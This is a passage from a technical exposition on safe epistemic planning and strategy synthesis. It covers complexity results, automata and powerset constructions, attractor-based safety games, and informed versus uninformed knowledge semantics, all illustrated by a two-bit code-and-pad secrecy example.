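*Small Undecidable Problems in Epistemic Planning* (Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2018) gives the smallest example, which imitates a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next symbol depends on its current symbol and those of its two neighbours. This automaton has 18 symbols and can simulate any computer program. Each world represents a cell. Agent a can't tell an even-numbered world from the one on its right, and agent b can't tell it from the one on its left. Five facts encode the symbol, and a sixth marks the even-numbered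 worlds. The action's postconditions determine the neighbouring symbols from what a and b consider possible, then compute the new symbol.

There is only one action, so plans differ only in how often they repeat it. Even so, no algorithm can tell in every case whether some number of repetitions reaches the goal. The action and the goal are the same for every input, and only the initial model varies. The goal formula uses common knowledge (everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), but with two additional actions, it no longer needs to.

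All these results also hold for safe planning. If *bad* is ⊥, every plan is safe and the problem is ordinary plan existence. In the unrestricted setting, the constraint doesn't make planning harder, since the monitoring fact b turns safe planning into ordinary planning. But the postcondition for b mentions knowledge, so for the decidable classes we need to look at the algorithms.

### What the check adds in the decidable classes

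Bolander and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the combination of models that grow and preconditions that refer to knowledge. Removing either one makes plan existence decidable. The middle column below comes from their survey, and the last column follows from the derivations in the rest of this part and in the next part.

| Actions available | Plan existence | Safe plan existence |
|---|---|---|
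| Public announcements | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Public actions | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Propositional actions that change no facts | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Propositional actions | decidable | decidable |
| Any actions, but at most n steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. The hardest problems in each class are called complete.

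**Public announcements.** Each informative announcement removes at least one world, so a model with n worlds allows at most n − 1 of them. Uninformative announcements can be ignored, since leaving them out of a safe plan introduces no new states. An algorithm can therefore guess a sequence of at most n − 1 announcements, compute the updates, and evaluate *bad* in each model along the way, all in polynomial time. This puts safe planning in NP, and it is NP-hard because ordinary planning is a special case.

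*Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber, 2015) also proves membership in NP, for planning with announcements of facts only, but its proof is harder to extend to safety constraints. Such announcements give the same final model in any order, so the algorithm guesses which ones to make and ignores their order. With a constraint, the order can matter. Suppose again that e must never have the pad while a lacks the code. Reading p aloud and then publishing q is safe, but publishing q first is not.

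The same paper shows why even this restricted problem is NP-hard. For a propositional formula with variables x₁, …, x_m, the reduction uses a model in which an agent considers m worlds possible, one for each variable, with p_i true only in the i-th. Announcing ¬p_i removes the i-th world. The goal is the original formula with each x_i replaced by "the agent considers p_i possible". Finding announcements that reach the goal then amounts to finding truth values that satisfy the formula.

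**Public actions.** When public actions can change facts, a plan may have to be exponentially long, so storing it could take exponential memory. But the model never grows, so the algorithm can store only the current one. At each step it evaluates *bad* in the current model, guesses an action and replaces the model with the updated one. By Savitch's theorem, an algorithm that guesses can be made deterministic and still use only polynomial memory. With n initial worlds and m facts, each world has either disappeared or has one of 2^m combinations of truth values, so there are at most (2^m + 1)^n different models (625 for four worlds and two facts). If a safe plan visits a model twice, the steps in between can be removed and the plan remains safe, so the algorithm can count its steps and stop at this bound.

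**Propositional actions that change no facts.** Private messages about facts are typical of this class. Models can grow, but the actions commute, and an action with E events has no further effect on formulas of depth d after E^d repetitions. The algorithm for ordinary planning guesses how often to use each action and checks the final state in polynomial memory, without writing out the model. Here too, the safety constraint means that checking only the final state is not enough. The algorithm can instead start with all counts at zero and increase them one at a time, evaluating *bad* after every increase. If d is at least the depth of both *goal* and *bad*, the counts determine the truth of both formulas. Only the current counts need to be in memory, so safe planning stays in PSPACE.

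**Plans of bounded length.** A limit on the number of steps gives an algorithm for any kind of action. The complexity result assumes that the limit n is written in unary, so that a longer limit counts as a longer input. Bolander and colleagues express the existence of a plan as a formula with an operator ⟨A⟩φ, "some available action can occur and makes φ true". We can build the constraint into that formula:

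φ₀ = goal ∧ ¬bad, and φ_{k+1} = ¬bad ∧ (goal ∨ ⟨A⟩φ_k).

The formula φ_n is true in the initial state exactly when a safe plan of at most n steps exists. Its length grows linearly with n, so the bounded problem stays in PSPACE. If φ_n is false there, a longer safe plan may still exist.

Bolander and colleagues show that adding only public announcements of depth 1 to propositional actions makes planning undecidable for the class as a whole. So a model that lets c announce "e does not know the code", in addition to the reset action, falls outside the first four rows of the table. The two-bit example itself remains easy, because its models never need more than four worlds.

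### An automaton that accepts exactly the safe plans

Reset is propositional, but it changes facts and isn't public, so the two-bit example falls under the fourth row of the table. Yu, Wen and Liu proved in 2013 that plan existence is decidable for such actions. A year later, Aucher and colleagues gave a different proof that produces a single description of all solution plans.

Their description is a finite automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads a word (a sequence of letters), changes state with each letter and accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state. The letters are the worlds and events, so each history is a word. The automaton has a start state and one state for each valuation, or combination of truth values of the facts. In the two-bit example the valuations are 11, 10, 01 and 00. Reading an initial world leads to its valuation. After that, an event is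 allowed only if the current valuation satisfies its precondition, and its postconditions give the next valuation. From 11, "c sets p to false" leads to 01, while "p differs from q" is not allowed. The automaton accepts exactly the possible histories. This works only because the actions are propositional. If a precondition mentioned knowledge, the current facts would not determine whether the event could occur.

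Aucher and colleagues give each agent a transducer, an automaton that reads two words in parallel, to accept the pairs of histories the agent can't tell apart. The transducer needs only one state, because it compares the two words position by position and the valuation automaton then checks that both are genuine histories. Infinite structures that finite automata can describe in this way are called automatic structures.

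Next, we make knowledge visible in the states with a powerset construction, which adds, for each agent, the set of valuations that the agent considers possible. When an event occurs, we update this set by applying every event that the agent can't tell from the actual one, wherever its precondition holds. In the two-bit example, only twelve states are reachable from world 11. The table leaves out c, who always knows the exact valuation.

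| State | Actual valuation | Possible for a | Possible for e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11, 01 | 11, 10, 01, 00 | initial |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 11, 00 | goal |
| 3 | 11 | 11, 01 | 11, 01 | neither |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 11, 10, 01, 00 | goal |
| 5 | 01 | 01 | 11, 10, 01, 00 | goal |
| 6 | 11 | 11 | 11, 01 | goal |
| 7 | 01 | 01 | 11, 01 | goal |
| 8 | 01 | 01 | 10, 01 | goal |
| 9 | 11 | 11 | 11, 10 | bad |
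| 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 | bad |
| 11 | 01 | 01 | 01, 00 | bad |
| 12 | 01 | 01 | 01 | bad |

Here "goal" means that agent a knows the code and agent e doesn't. The masked announcement leads from state 1 to state 2, publishing q leads to state 3, and reset leads to state 4 or 5.

Sets of valuations are enough for formulas of depth 1. To evaluate "a knows that e does not know the code", we need to know what e considers possible in each situation that a considers possible. We therefore repeat the construction, using sets of the enlarged states in place of sets of valuations. Each repetition can make the automaton exponentially larger. The valuation automaton is already exponential in the number of facts, so for formulas with nesting depth k, Aucher and colleagues obtain an algorithm that runs in (k+1)-fold exponential time. For a goal of depth 1, the bound is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of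 a polynomial. They left open whether the bound is optimal.

For ordinary planning, the states where the goal is true become the accepting states. The automaton then accepts exactly the solution plans, and a plan exists if some path leads from the start to an accepting state. Bolander and colleagues point out that one can also check whether there are infinitely many plans, or assign costs to events to find the lowest-cost plan.

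To find a safe plan, we build the automaton for depth k, where k is the larger of the nesting depths of *goal* and *bad*, and then delete every state where *bad* is true. Each history follows a single path through the original automaton, and this path passes through a deleted state exactly when some stage of the history is bad. The remaining automaton therefore accepts exactly the plans that are safe throughout and end in the goal. This extra step takes at most one pass through the automaton, so the time bound is unchanged. In the example, states 9 to 12 are deleted. The automaton no longer accepts "Read p aloud, then reset", because that plan goes from state 1 through state 9 to state 4.

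The deletion has to come after the powerset construction. If we removed the bad histories before computing the sets, the agents would appear to learn that no bad history had occurred, which is the same mistake as adding the constraint to the preconditions.

A plan that is safe for ever must reach the goal and leave c able to continue without entering a bad state. After deleting the bad states, we repeatedly delete any state from which no event leads to a remaining state. The goal states that remain are those from which c can continue safely for ever. In the two-bit example all six remain, because c can always do nothing.

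Bolander and colleagues describe a more general method that uses first-order logic. An algorithm can decide any first-order statement about an automatic structure, because automata have operations that correspond to "and", "not" and "there exists". The existence of a safe plan can be written as such a statement: there is a history that starts in the actual world, uses only available events and satisfies *goal*, and no initial part of it, including the whole history, satisfies *bad*. A two-tape automaton can recognise when one history is an initial part of another, so this gives a second proof that the safe problem is decidable.

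However, automata do not make every infinite problem manageable. Lê Cong and colleagues also consider initial models that are infinite but automatic. Planning from these models is undecidable even with one public action and two facts, although public actions are among the easier cases when the model is finite.

### Protocols: trees of plans

The full set of histories forms a tree from each initial world. For Aucher and colleagues, a protocol for the actual world is a part of its tree that satisfies a given CTL\*K formula. Such a formula can require something on every branch (A) or on at least one branch (E). For example,

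A G ¬bad ∧ E X K_a p ∧ E X K_a ¬p

requires that e never learn the code on any branch, and that the protocol offer one first step after which a knows that the code is 1 and another after which he knows that it is 0. No single plan can do both. A protocol that lets c choose either outcome of reset and then do nothing satisfies the formula. This kind of branching leaves the choice to c. If someone else chose the branch, c would need a strategy.

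To find a protocol, Aucher and colleagues use the powerset construction again and then apply standard automata methods for games. The problem is decidable in (k+1)-fold exponential time for nesting depth k ≥ 1, and in doubly exponential time for k = 0.

The definition of knowledge limits what such a protocol guarantees. K_e ranges over all histories that the actions allow, including those outside the protocol, so the agents do not know which protocol c follows. Suppose c makes the masked announcement if the code is 1 and does nothing if it is 0. An eavesdropper who knows this rule learns the code from whether c speaks. Under the definition, though, she learns only that the two bits are equal. A modeller who expects the protocol to become known needs a different definition of knowledge in which the agents rule out histories that the protocol excludes.

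### Chain monadic second-order logic

CTL\*K also can't express some regular patterns in time. *Chain-Monadic Second Order Logic over Regular Automatic Trees and Epistemic Planning Synthesis* (Douéneau-Tabot, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2018) gives the example that every 20 steps, all drones must know that a region is safe, whatever they know in between. In the two-bit example, c might similarly have to ensure that a knows the current code at every tenth step, while e never knows it.

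Monadic second-order logic is expressive enough, since its formulas can refer to arbitrary sets of histories as well as single ones. But it is undecidable once the tree includes a relation linking all histories of the same length, which is needed to model an agent who observes only the number of steps. Douéneau-Tabot and colleagues therefore restrict the sets to chains, whose members all lie on one branch, and prove that the resulting logic is decidable for the trees that propositional actions generate. Chains help because a branch with some of its histories marked is an infinite word with marks on its letters, which an automaton for infinite words can read.

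Planners don't have to write objectives directly in this logic. The paper translates into it a more readable language that extends CTL\*K with fixed points, which are formulas that refer back to themselves. The requirement on a becomes

X¹⁰ νZ.(Kw_a p ∧ X¹⁰ Z),

where X¹⁰ means "ten steps later". The part that begins with νZ says that a knows the code now and that the same statement Z is true again ten steps later, and so on without end. Adding G ¬bad keeps the code from e throughout. From such a formula, the method builds an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite plans that satisfy it.

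Some weaker safety constraints are also useful and don't need fixed points. In one of the paper's examples, an intruder must never know the location of a piece of jewellery for more than three consecutive steps. If we put the same limit on e's knowledge of the code, reading p aloud and then resetting it becomes acceptable, because e knows the code for only one step. This limit would make sense if a thief needed at least four steps to open the door.

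The extra expressiveness comes with a much weaker bound on running time. Each alternation between "there exists" and "for all" in the formula can add another exponential, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time for all formulas. Douéneau-Tabot and colleagues suggest testing whether the automata that arise in practice are that large.

Chains also can't describe a protocol, because a protocol is a set of histories spread over many branches. Selecting one would require full monadic second-order logic, which is undecidable on these trees. In 2018 it was still an open question whether some logic in between could handle protocols with requirements such as the ten-step rule.

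## Finding a safe strategy against an environment

A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, so it can fail if someone else acts between its steps. Suppose an environment, representing everything outside c's control, takes turns with c and moves first. On each of its turns, it either publishes the pad q or does nothing. The only actions available to c are the masked announcement, doing nothing, and a reset that the rules permit only after the pad has become public. If the environment starts by publishing q, a masked announcement would give e the code, so c must reset. If the environment never publishes q, c can't reset and must make the masked announcement. A fixed sequence fails against one of these environments, whichever of the two actions it uses first. So c needs a strategy of resetting if the pad is public and otherwise making the masked announcement.

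### Controller synthesis

Maubert and colleagues (2019) call the search for such a strategy the controller synthesis problem. Its input is a pointed epistemic model M, w, a goal formula φ and an action model whose events fall into two sets, A_ctr for the controller and A_env for the environment. The controller moves first and the two alternate, so it is the controller's turn after a history w α₁ … αₙ exactly when n is even.

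A strategy σ maps each history where the controller moves to an event in A_ctr that can occur there. An outcome of σ is an infinite play in which the controller follows σ and the environment chooses freely from A_env. The strategy is winning if φ is true at some moment in every outcome. The problem is to decide whether a winning strategy exists, though the paper's algorithms can also produce one.

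Both players know the actual world and see every event, so c can be the controller in the four-world example but not in the eight-world variant, where she lacks full information. The agents a and e only watch and update their knowledge. The environment's knowledge makes no difference, because σ must win against every sequence of moves the environment could make.

Plan existence is the special case of controller synthesis in which the environment can only do nothing, so controller synthesis is also undecidable for unrestricted actions. A smaller problem is that the definition and the paper's algorithms differ when the environment has no available move. The definition considers only infinite plays, so a strategy that always blocks the environment has no outcomes and wins trivially, but the algorithms count a blocked environment as a failure for the controller. The 2020 sequel by Maubert and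 colleagues assumes that some action is always available. This holds in the two-bit example because the environment can always do nothing.

### The alternating algorithm

An alternating algorithm can make existential choices, where it accepts if at least one option leads to acceptance, and universal choices, where it accepts only if every option does. In *Logic and Games*, Grädel (2016) defines acceptance through a game in which the algorithm accepts exactly when the existential player has a winning strategy against the universal player. Controller synthesis fits this definition, with the controller's moves as existential choices and the environment's as universal ones.

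For public announcements, Maubert and colleagues use the algorithm in steps 2 to 5 below. Step 1 is an addition that keeps the strategy safe until it reaches the goal.

1. If *bad* is true in the current pointed model, reject.
2. If *goal* is true, accept.
3. If the limit on the number of moves has been reached, reject.
4. On the controller's turn, choose an available event existentially. On the environment's turn, choose one universally.
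5. Replace the current model with its product update and go back to step 1.

The first two steps must come in this order, or the algorithm would accept reading p aloud.

The published algorithm limits the number of moves in a play to the number of worlds in the initial model, n, because announcements only remove worlds. This limit is too low if the environment is allowed to do nothing on its turn. With four worlds, c may need three announcements that each remove one world, and the environment's two idle moves between them make five moves in total. A limit of 2n is enough, because a play passes through at most n different models and a winning strategy never needs to return to the same model with the same player to move. This limit is still polynomial, so the complexity result still holds.

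The algorithm therefore runs in alternating polynomial time, which equals PSPACE. Grädel proves that every problem solvable in alternating polynomial time is in PSPACE by searching the tree of choices depth first. The search stores only one branch at a time, and each branch has polynomial length.

The matching lower bound comes from quantified Boolean formulas such as ∃x₁∀x₂∃x₃∀x₄ χ. We can read this formula as a game in which c chooses x₁ and x₃, the environment chooses x₂ and x₄, and c wins if χ is true. Maubert and colleagues encode it in a model with two worlds, w_i and u_i, for each variable, plus the actual world. In round i, the player whose turn it is must make an announcement that removes u_i and can choose whether it also removes w_i. The variable x_i counts as true if w_i remains. The missing u-worlds show which variables already have a value, and preconditions based on this force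 the players to set each variable once and in order.

### Public and propositional actions

When public actions can change facts, a play may need exponentially many moves. As in planning, the algorithm for this class can store just the current model and a step counter, which takes polynomial memory. Alternating polynomial space equals EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

The EXPTIME lower bound doesn't depend on knowledge. Maubert and colleagues derive it from conditional planning, where an action can have several possible effects and the planner sees which one occurs. They use a model with a single world. The controller chooses an action, a variable stores that choice, and the environment then chooses one of the action's effects.

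The upper bound also covers some actions that aren't public. Suppose c whispers the code to a while e sees her whisper but can't hear her. The two events, "p is true" and "p is false", have contradictory preconditions, so each world matches only one of them and the model doesn't grow. The paper calls such action models separable.

Propositional actions can make the model grow, so the algorithm can't just store the current model. Maubert and colleagues instead build a finite game graph whose positions record the last event, the current facts and whose turn it is. With m facts, w initial worlds and e events, the graph has at most w + e × 2^(m+1) positions. For the two-bit example, with nine events for c and three for the environment, the bound is 4 + 12 × 8 = 100. Each position must include the last event because an agent's uncertainty depends on which events he can tell apart.

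Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat proved in 2015 that games on such graphs with a goal of modal depth k can be solved in time k-fold exponential in the size of the graph. The graph's size is exponential in the number of facts, so the total time is (k+1)-fold exponential in that number. Their theorem covers only reaching a goal. To also avoid bad states, we can apply the powerset construction to the game graph, with k again the larger of the modal depths of *goal* and *bad*. This gives an ordinary game on a larger finite graph, which can be solved in time linear in the size of that graph, so the bound stays the same.

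| Actions available | Plan | Strategy | Strategy that is safe until the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcements | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Public actions | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Propositional actions | decidable | (k+1)-fold exponential time | (k+1)-fold exponential time |
| Any actions | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

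The results in the last column are derived here from those for the original problem. Step 1 adds one polynomial-time evaluation per move, and setting *bad* to ⊥ restores the original problem, so the lower bounds carry over. The environment makes the problem harder in the first two rows, while the constraint adds almost no difficulty.

If safety must hold forever, the algorithm can't stop when it reaches the goal. Maubert and colleagues left goals in temporal logic to future work in their 2019 paper and took them up in the sequel. There they prove that, for public announcements, the problem remains PSPACE-complete for formulas without X in which no temporal operator occurs inside a knowledge operator. Both ¬bad U (goal ∧ ¬bad) and G ¬bad ∧ F goal have this form. The proof assumes a single initial world and players who move in a fixed rotation. The players in the sequel are agents who must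 act on what they know, but this restriction has no effect with public actions and one initial world, so the result also applies to an omniscient controller.

For public actions and arbitrary LTLK formulas, the sequel's algorithm takes doubly exponential time. No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, because the problem includes synthesis for ordinary temporal logic. For our two simpler constraint patterns, the problem is in EXPTIME. We can build the exponentially large graph of all models and solve the game on it in time linear in the graph's size.

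### Solving a safety game backwards

Once the game is a finite graph, we can find all the positions from which c can stay safe by working backwards from the bad ones. Each position belongs to c or to the environment, and its successors are the positions that a single move can reach. Let X₀ be the set of bad positions. To get Xᵢ₊₁ from Xᵢ, add

- every environment position with at least one successor in Xᵢ, and
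- every position of c whose successors all lie in Xᵢ.

On a finite graph, this process eventually stops adding positions. The final set is the environment's *attractor* of the bad positions. From any position in it, the environment can force a bad state by always moving to a position that entered the set in an earlier round. When c moves from a position in the set, all her moves also lead to positions that entered earlier, so she can't avoid a bad state.

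From a position outside the attractor, the environment has no move into it, and c always has at least one move that stays out, as *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states in a general form. She can therefore avoid bad states forever by choosing any such move on each of her turns, and she doesn't need to remember how she reached the current position.

Grädel gives a version of the computation that runs in linear time. Each position has a counter for the number of its successors that have not yet entered the attractor. When a position enters, the algorithm lowers the counter of each predecessor by one. A predecessor that belongs to the environment enters immediately, and one that belongs to c enters when its counter reaches zero. The algorithm looks at each move only once.

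To solve G ¬bad ∧ F goal, we delete the environment's attractor of the bad positions and then compute c's attractor of the goal positions in what remains. The second computation swaps the players' roles, so a position of c needs one successor in the set and an environment position needs all of its successors in the set. The deletion loses no solutions, because the environment can force a bad state from any deleted position. After reaching the goal, c can make any moves that stay in the remaining graph, so she only has to remember whether she has reached the goal.

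Safety until the goal requires a different computation. We start from the positions where *goal* is true and *bad* is false and compute c's attractor of them, never adding a bad position. Deleting the environment's attractor first could remove positions where c has already reached the goal and no longer needs to avoid bad positions.

Some tasks require reaching the goal again and again, for example if a must keep learning new codes while e never learns any. *Games on Graphs*, a 2023 textbook by Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, covers games on graphs at length, and *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) lists running times for several objectives. Solving a reachability game or a safety game takes time proportional to the number of edges. If the goal must be reached infinitely often while staying safe, solving the game takes time proportional to the number of edges times the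 number of positions.

### The two-bit example as a game with ten positions

Suppose now that c moves first and has only her four public actions: reading p aloud, making the masked announcement, publishing q and doing nothing. The environment can publish q or do nothing. From world 11, the players can reach five epistemic models. The table lists the models each player can produce in one move.

| Model | Worlds left | Status | c can move to | The environment can move to |
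|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11, 10, 01, 00 | neither | Start, Masked, Pad, Code | Start, Pad |
| Masked | 11, 00 | goal | Masked, All | Masked, All |
| Pad | 11, 01 | neither | Pad, All | Pad |
| Code | 11, 10 | bad | Code, All | Code, All |
| All | 11 | bad | All | All |

"Goal" again means that a knows the code and e doesn't. The game has ten positions, two for each of the five models, depending on whose turn it is. The earlier bound for public actions would have allowed up to 625 models.

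The backward computation starts with the four positions in which the model is Code or All. In the first round, it adds Masked with the environment to move, because publishing q there leads to All. In the second round, it adds Masked with c to move, because c can only leave the model as it is, which lets the environment publish q, or reveal more herself, which gives e the code at once. The third round adds nothing.

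The four remaining positions are Start and Pad, each with either player to move. In all of them c can stay safe forever by doing nothing, but *goal* is false in both models, so no strategy achieves G ¬bad ∧ F goal.

For safety until the goal, we start from the two Masked positions, where c has already succeeded. The next round adds the Start position where c moves next, because she can make the masked announcement. It doesn't add the Start position where the environment moves next, because the environment could publish q and lead to Pad, where anything c says that tells a the code also tells e. The computation then stops.

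| Position | Can c stay safe for ever? | Can c reach the goal safely? | Can c do both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, c to move | yes | yes | no |
| Start, environment to move | yes | no | no |
| Masked, either to move | no | yes | no |
| Pad, either to move | yes | no | no |
| Code or All, either to move | no | no | no |

In the initial position, c can either keep the code from e forever or get it to a before e has it, but no strategy does both. The second row shows that an idle first move keeps e ignorant but lets the environment publish the pad before c has used it.

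### Making safety for ever possible

The reset action changes the result. It isn't public, so the five models are no longer enough, and we need the twelve states of the powerset automaton. With two possible players to move, these give 24 positions, eight of which are bad. The backward computation adds only two more, which are the environment's turns in the two states where c has announced whether p equals q and e needs only the pad to work out the code. When it is c's turn in these states, she can reset the code before the environment publishes anything, so those two positions stay safe.

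Fourteen positions remain, and c can win from all of them. At the start, she resets p and then does nothing, because the pad is useless to e after a reset. The same strategy works if the environment publishes q first.

As before, reset only delivers a new code. To send the original one, c needs an action that uses the pad and destroys it in the same step. A public action with precondition p ↔ q and postcondition q := ⊤ does this, along with a matching version for the case where p and q differ. The first version leaves the worlds 11 and 00, as the masked announcement does, and then changes 00 to 01. The receiver a remembers the old pad, so he can tell these two worlds apart and knows the original value of p, but the eavesdropper can't distinguish them. The environment can still publish the current value of q, but everyone already knows that q is true, so p stays secret forever.

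Making the announcement and destroying the pad in two separate moves would fail, because the environment could publish the pad in between. Without an opponent, it would make no difference whether the moves were combined or separate, since nobody could act between them.

### When the environment is not hostile

Maubert and colleagues describe the environment in their games as "purely antagonistic". This assumption is right if the environment works with e. If the environment is a careless colleague or a faulty machine, a strategy that wins against every possible behaviour still works, but requiring one may rule out strategies that would be good enough in practice.

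Suppose that after the masked announcement the environment publishes q with probability 1/10 on each turn, independently of everything else. The probability that e still doesn't know the code is about 59% after five turns and 12% after twenty, and it tends to zero. If we demand safety for ever with probability 1, a random environment that gives every available move at least some fixed positive probability is no easier to handle than a hostile one. From any position in the attractor, it can make exactly the harmful moves by chance.

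However, the hostile analysis has the same result even if the probability is one in a million per turn. If the code only has to stay secret for a thousand turns, the risk is then about 0.1%, which c may be willing to accept. In *Game-Theoretic Approach*, Perelli (2024) classifies stochastic games separately from deterministic ones. If the environment's probabilities are known and no other opponent acts, the game becomes a Markov decision process, in which c can look for the strategy with the highest probability of reaching the goal safely. But she may not know these probabilities, and a wrong estimate can make a dangerous strategy look acceptable.

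Randomness helps more with reaching a goal than with safety. Suppose c wants a to know the code and e to know the pad, as in the earlier example where she retired the pad, but only the environment can publish q. A hostile environment can prevent this by staying idle forever. If the environment instead publishes q with probability 1/10 on each turn, c can reset the code and wait. She then reaches the goal with probability 1, and e never learns the code.

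An analysis that assumes a hostile environment also can't rank strategies when none of them wins against every environment. With public actions only, no strategy guarantees G ¬bad ∧ F goal, whether c makes the masked announcement, reads the code aloud or does nothing. But making the masked announcement and then doing nothing succeeds if the environment never publishes q, while the other two options never succeed. When no winning strategy exists, c can look for one that no other strategy *dominates*. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more.

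If c doesn't know the probabilities but is willing to make an assumption about the environment, she can write the assumption into the objective. Let l be a fact that starts false and becomes true when the environment publishes the pad. The formula

(¬bad U (goal ∧ ¬bad)) ∧ (G ¬l → G ¬bad)

requires safety until the goal in every case, and safety for ever only if the environment never publishes q. The masked announcement followed by doing nothing satisfies it against every environment. The formula is in LTLK and all the actions are public, so the sequel's algorithm can solve the game.

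The assumption must be one that c can't make false herself. Suppose we replaced ¬l with ¬Kw_e q, "e does not know the pad". After the masked announcement, c could then publish q. This would give e the code, but it would also make the assumption false, so the play would still satisfy the formula.

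## When the acting agents do not know the exact state

Unlike a controller with full information, an agent inside the situation cannot make every move depend on the actual world. In the eight-world variant, the sender c knows both bits but can't tell 110, where the eavesdropper e lacks the pad, from 111, where e already holds it. The strategy "make the masked announcement if e lacks the pad, otherwise reset the code" would work for an outside controller, but c can't follow it because she never finds out whether e has the pad.

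### Uniform and distributed strategies

In the second half of their 2019 paper, Maubert and colleagues replace the controller and the environment with the agents themselves, who form two opposing teams and take turns. Each event belongs to one agent, and a variable in the model records whose turn it is. All agents know the value of this variable, and the agent who moves knows which actions are available to her. The sender c knows her available actions because she knows both bits, and so knows which version of each statement is true.

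The agents have *perfect recall*, meaning that they remember everything they have observed and know how many moves the players have made. Agents already have this property under the product update.

A strategy σ for agent i is *uniform* if σ(h) = σ(h′) for all histories h and h′ in which it is i's turn and which i can't tell apart. A *distributed strategy* consists of one uniform strategy for each member of a team. It wins from a set of initial worlds if the objective is true in every play that starts in one of these worlds and follows the team's strategies, whatever the opposing team does.

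Uniformity can decide whether a winning strategy exists. Suppose that c has only her four public actions and that the objective is

(¬r → F Kw_a p) ∧ G ¬Kw_e p.

The goal is for a to learn the code if e lacks the pad, and for e never to learn it. An outside controller can achieve this from 110 by making the masked announcement and then doing nothing, and from 111 by always doing nothing. But c can't tell these worlds apart, and none of her public actions will help her do so. She must make the announcement in both worlds or in neither, so no uniform strategy wins from both.

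A teammate can solve the problem. Let b be a helper who knows whether e holds the pad but knows neither bit. He moves first and can announce whether r is true. If he says that e lacks the pad, c makes the masked announcement, and otherwise c does nothing. Both strategies are uniform, and together they win from all eight worlds. e learns nothing from the helper's statement, because she always knew whether she held the pad.

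### Safe in fact, or known to be safe

Now suppose c acts alone, with all five of her actions, and the plan must be safe until the goal. She can tell agent a the current code in one step by making the masked announcement or by resetting the code. The two actions differ in what e learns.

| First action of c | Does e know the code if the world is 110? | Does e know the code if the world is 111? |
|---|---|---|
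| Masked announcement | no | yes |
| Reset (either value) | no | no |

The actual world is 110, so the masked announcement is in fact safe. But c can't rule out 111, so she doesn't know it is safe. Reset is safe in both worlds, and c knows this.

Maubert and colleagues discuss this distinction in their 2020 paper on games with temporal goals. A strategy is *objectively winning* if it wins from the actual world, and *subjectively winning* if every member of the team knows that it wins. Each game has a set I of initial worlds, which contains only the actual world for objective winning and every world that at least one team member considers possible for subjective winning. Changing I changes only which plays must satisfy the objective, and the knowledge operators are still evaluated on the whole model.

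For a safety constraint, c usually needs a subjectively winning strategy, since an objectively safe one may be safe only by luck. But a subjectively winning strategy may not exist. Suppose that a needs the original code, stored in a fact s that no action changes. Reset then no longer helps. In 111, e knows the pad, so e learns the original code from any statement that a can learn it from. With her five actions, c therefore has an objectively winning strategy, the masked announcement, but no subjectively winning one.

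Agent c gains a subjectively winning strategy if she can also announce publicly whether s equals the current value of p. She first resets p, so that only she and a know its new value, and then makes the announcement. The receiver, a, can then work out s. The eavesdropper doesn't know the new value, so she can't work out s, whether or not she holds the old pad.

Besides winning in fact and everyone knowing it, Maubert and colleagues mention two other possible requirements for a team. These are distributed knowledge, which is what the members would know if they pooled their information, and common knowledge. For the team of c and b in world 110, the requirements correspond to the following sets.

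| What the team requires | Initial worlds from which the strategy must win |
|---|---|
| It wins in fact | 110 |
| Distributed knowledge that it wins | 110 |
| Every member knows that it wins | 110, 111, 100, 010, 000 |
| Common knowledge that it wins | all eight |

Suppose that b stays silent and c makes the masked announcement. This strategy achieves the objective that b and c had above from every world in which r is false. So b knows that it wins, but c doesn't. If b first announces whether r is true and c acts on what he says, the strategy wins from all eight worlds, and this can be common knowledge in the team.

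### Does the eavesdropper know the strategy?

Reset is safe in both worlds that c considers possible, but only if e can't predict the value c chooses. Suppose c always resets p to true. Under the definition of knowledge used so far, e doesn't know the code afterwards, because she considers it possible that c set p to false. But if e knows c's habit, she can infer that p is true.

*Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (Maubert and Murano, 2018) distinguishes two semantics. In the *uninformed semantics*, an agent considers a history possible if the rules allow it and it fits her observations. In the *informed semantics*, the history must also follow the strategies in use. The 2020 paper uses the uninformed semantics, as does epistemic planning based on DEL, where agents don't know which plan somebody is carrying out.

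The choice matters for each of three rules that c could follow when she resets the code in world 110.

| Rule for the reset | Uninformed e | Informed e | Informed e after q becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set p to true | doesn't know p | knows p | knows p |
| Copy q into p | doesn't know p | doesn't know p | knows p |
| Give p the value it already has | doesn't know p | doesn't know p | doesn't know p |

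Copying q works against an informed eavesdropper e as long as she doesn't know the pad. Once somebody publishes q, she also knows p. In 111 she knows the pad from the start, so copying q fails immediately. Keeping the old value of p is safe in both worlds, because she never knew that value and can't infer it from the pad alone.

This last rule also changes what agent a learns. He sees c set p to true. If he knows the rule, he can infer that p was true before, so he learns the original code from the reset, as he would from a whisper. If he doesn't know the rule, he learns only the current code.

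Agent c could also toss a coin. A strategy gives a single action for each history, so the modeller would have to represent the coin as a further fact that only c knows. Then c could copy this fact into p, and e could know the rule without knowing the result.

To test a finished strategy against informed agents, we can build it into the action model. For the rule "set p to true", we delete the event "c sets p to false". For the rule "copy q", we give "c sets p to true" the precondition q and "c sets p to false" the precondition ¬q. For the rule "keep the old value of p", the preconditions are p and ¬p. The ordinary product update then gives the informed columns of the table. Unlike adding a safety constraint to the preconditions, this gives the agents only information they are supposed to have. If the strategy depends on earlier moves, we have to add facts that record them.

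### Arguments for each semantics

The informed semantics suits agents who can talk to each other beforehand, since cooperating players may share their strategies, as Maubert and Murano point out. Much of the work on computing distributed strategies from requirements about knowledge and time also uses it, although not always explicitly. In that work, the strategies must make a formula true in the system restricted to the plays that follow them, so the knowledge operators cover only those plays.

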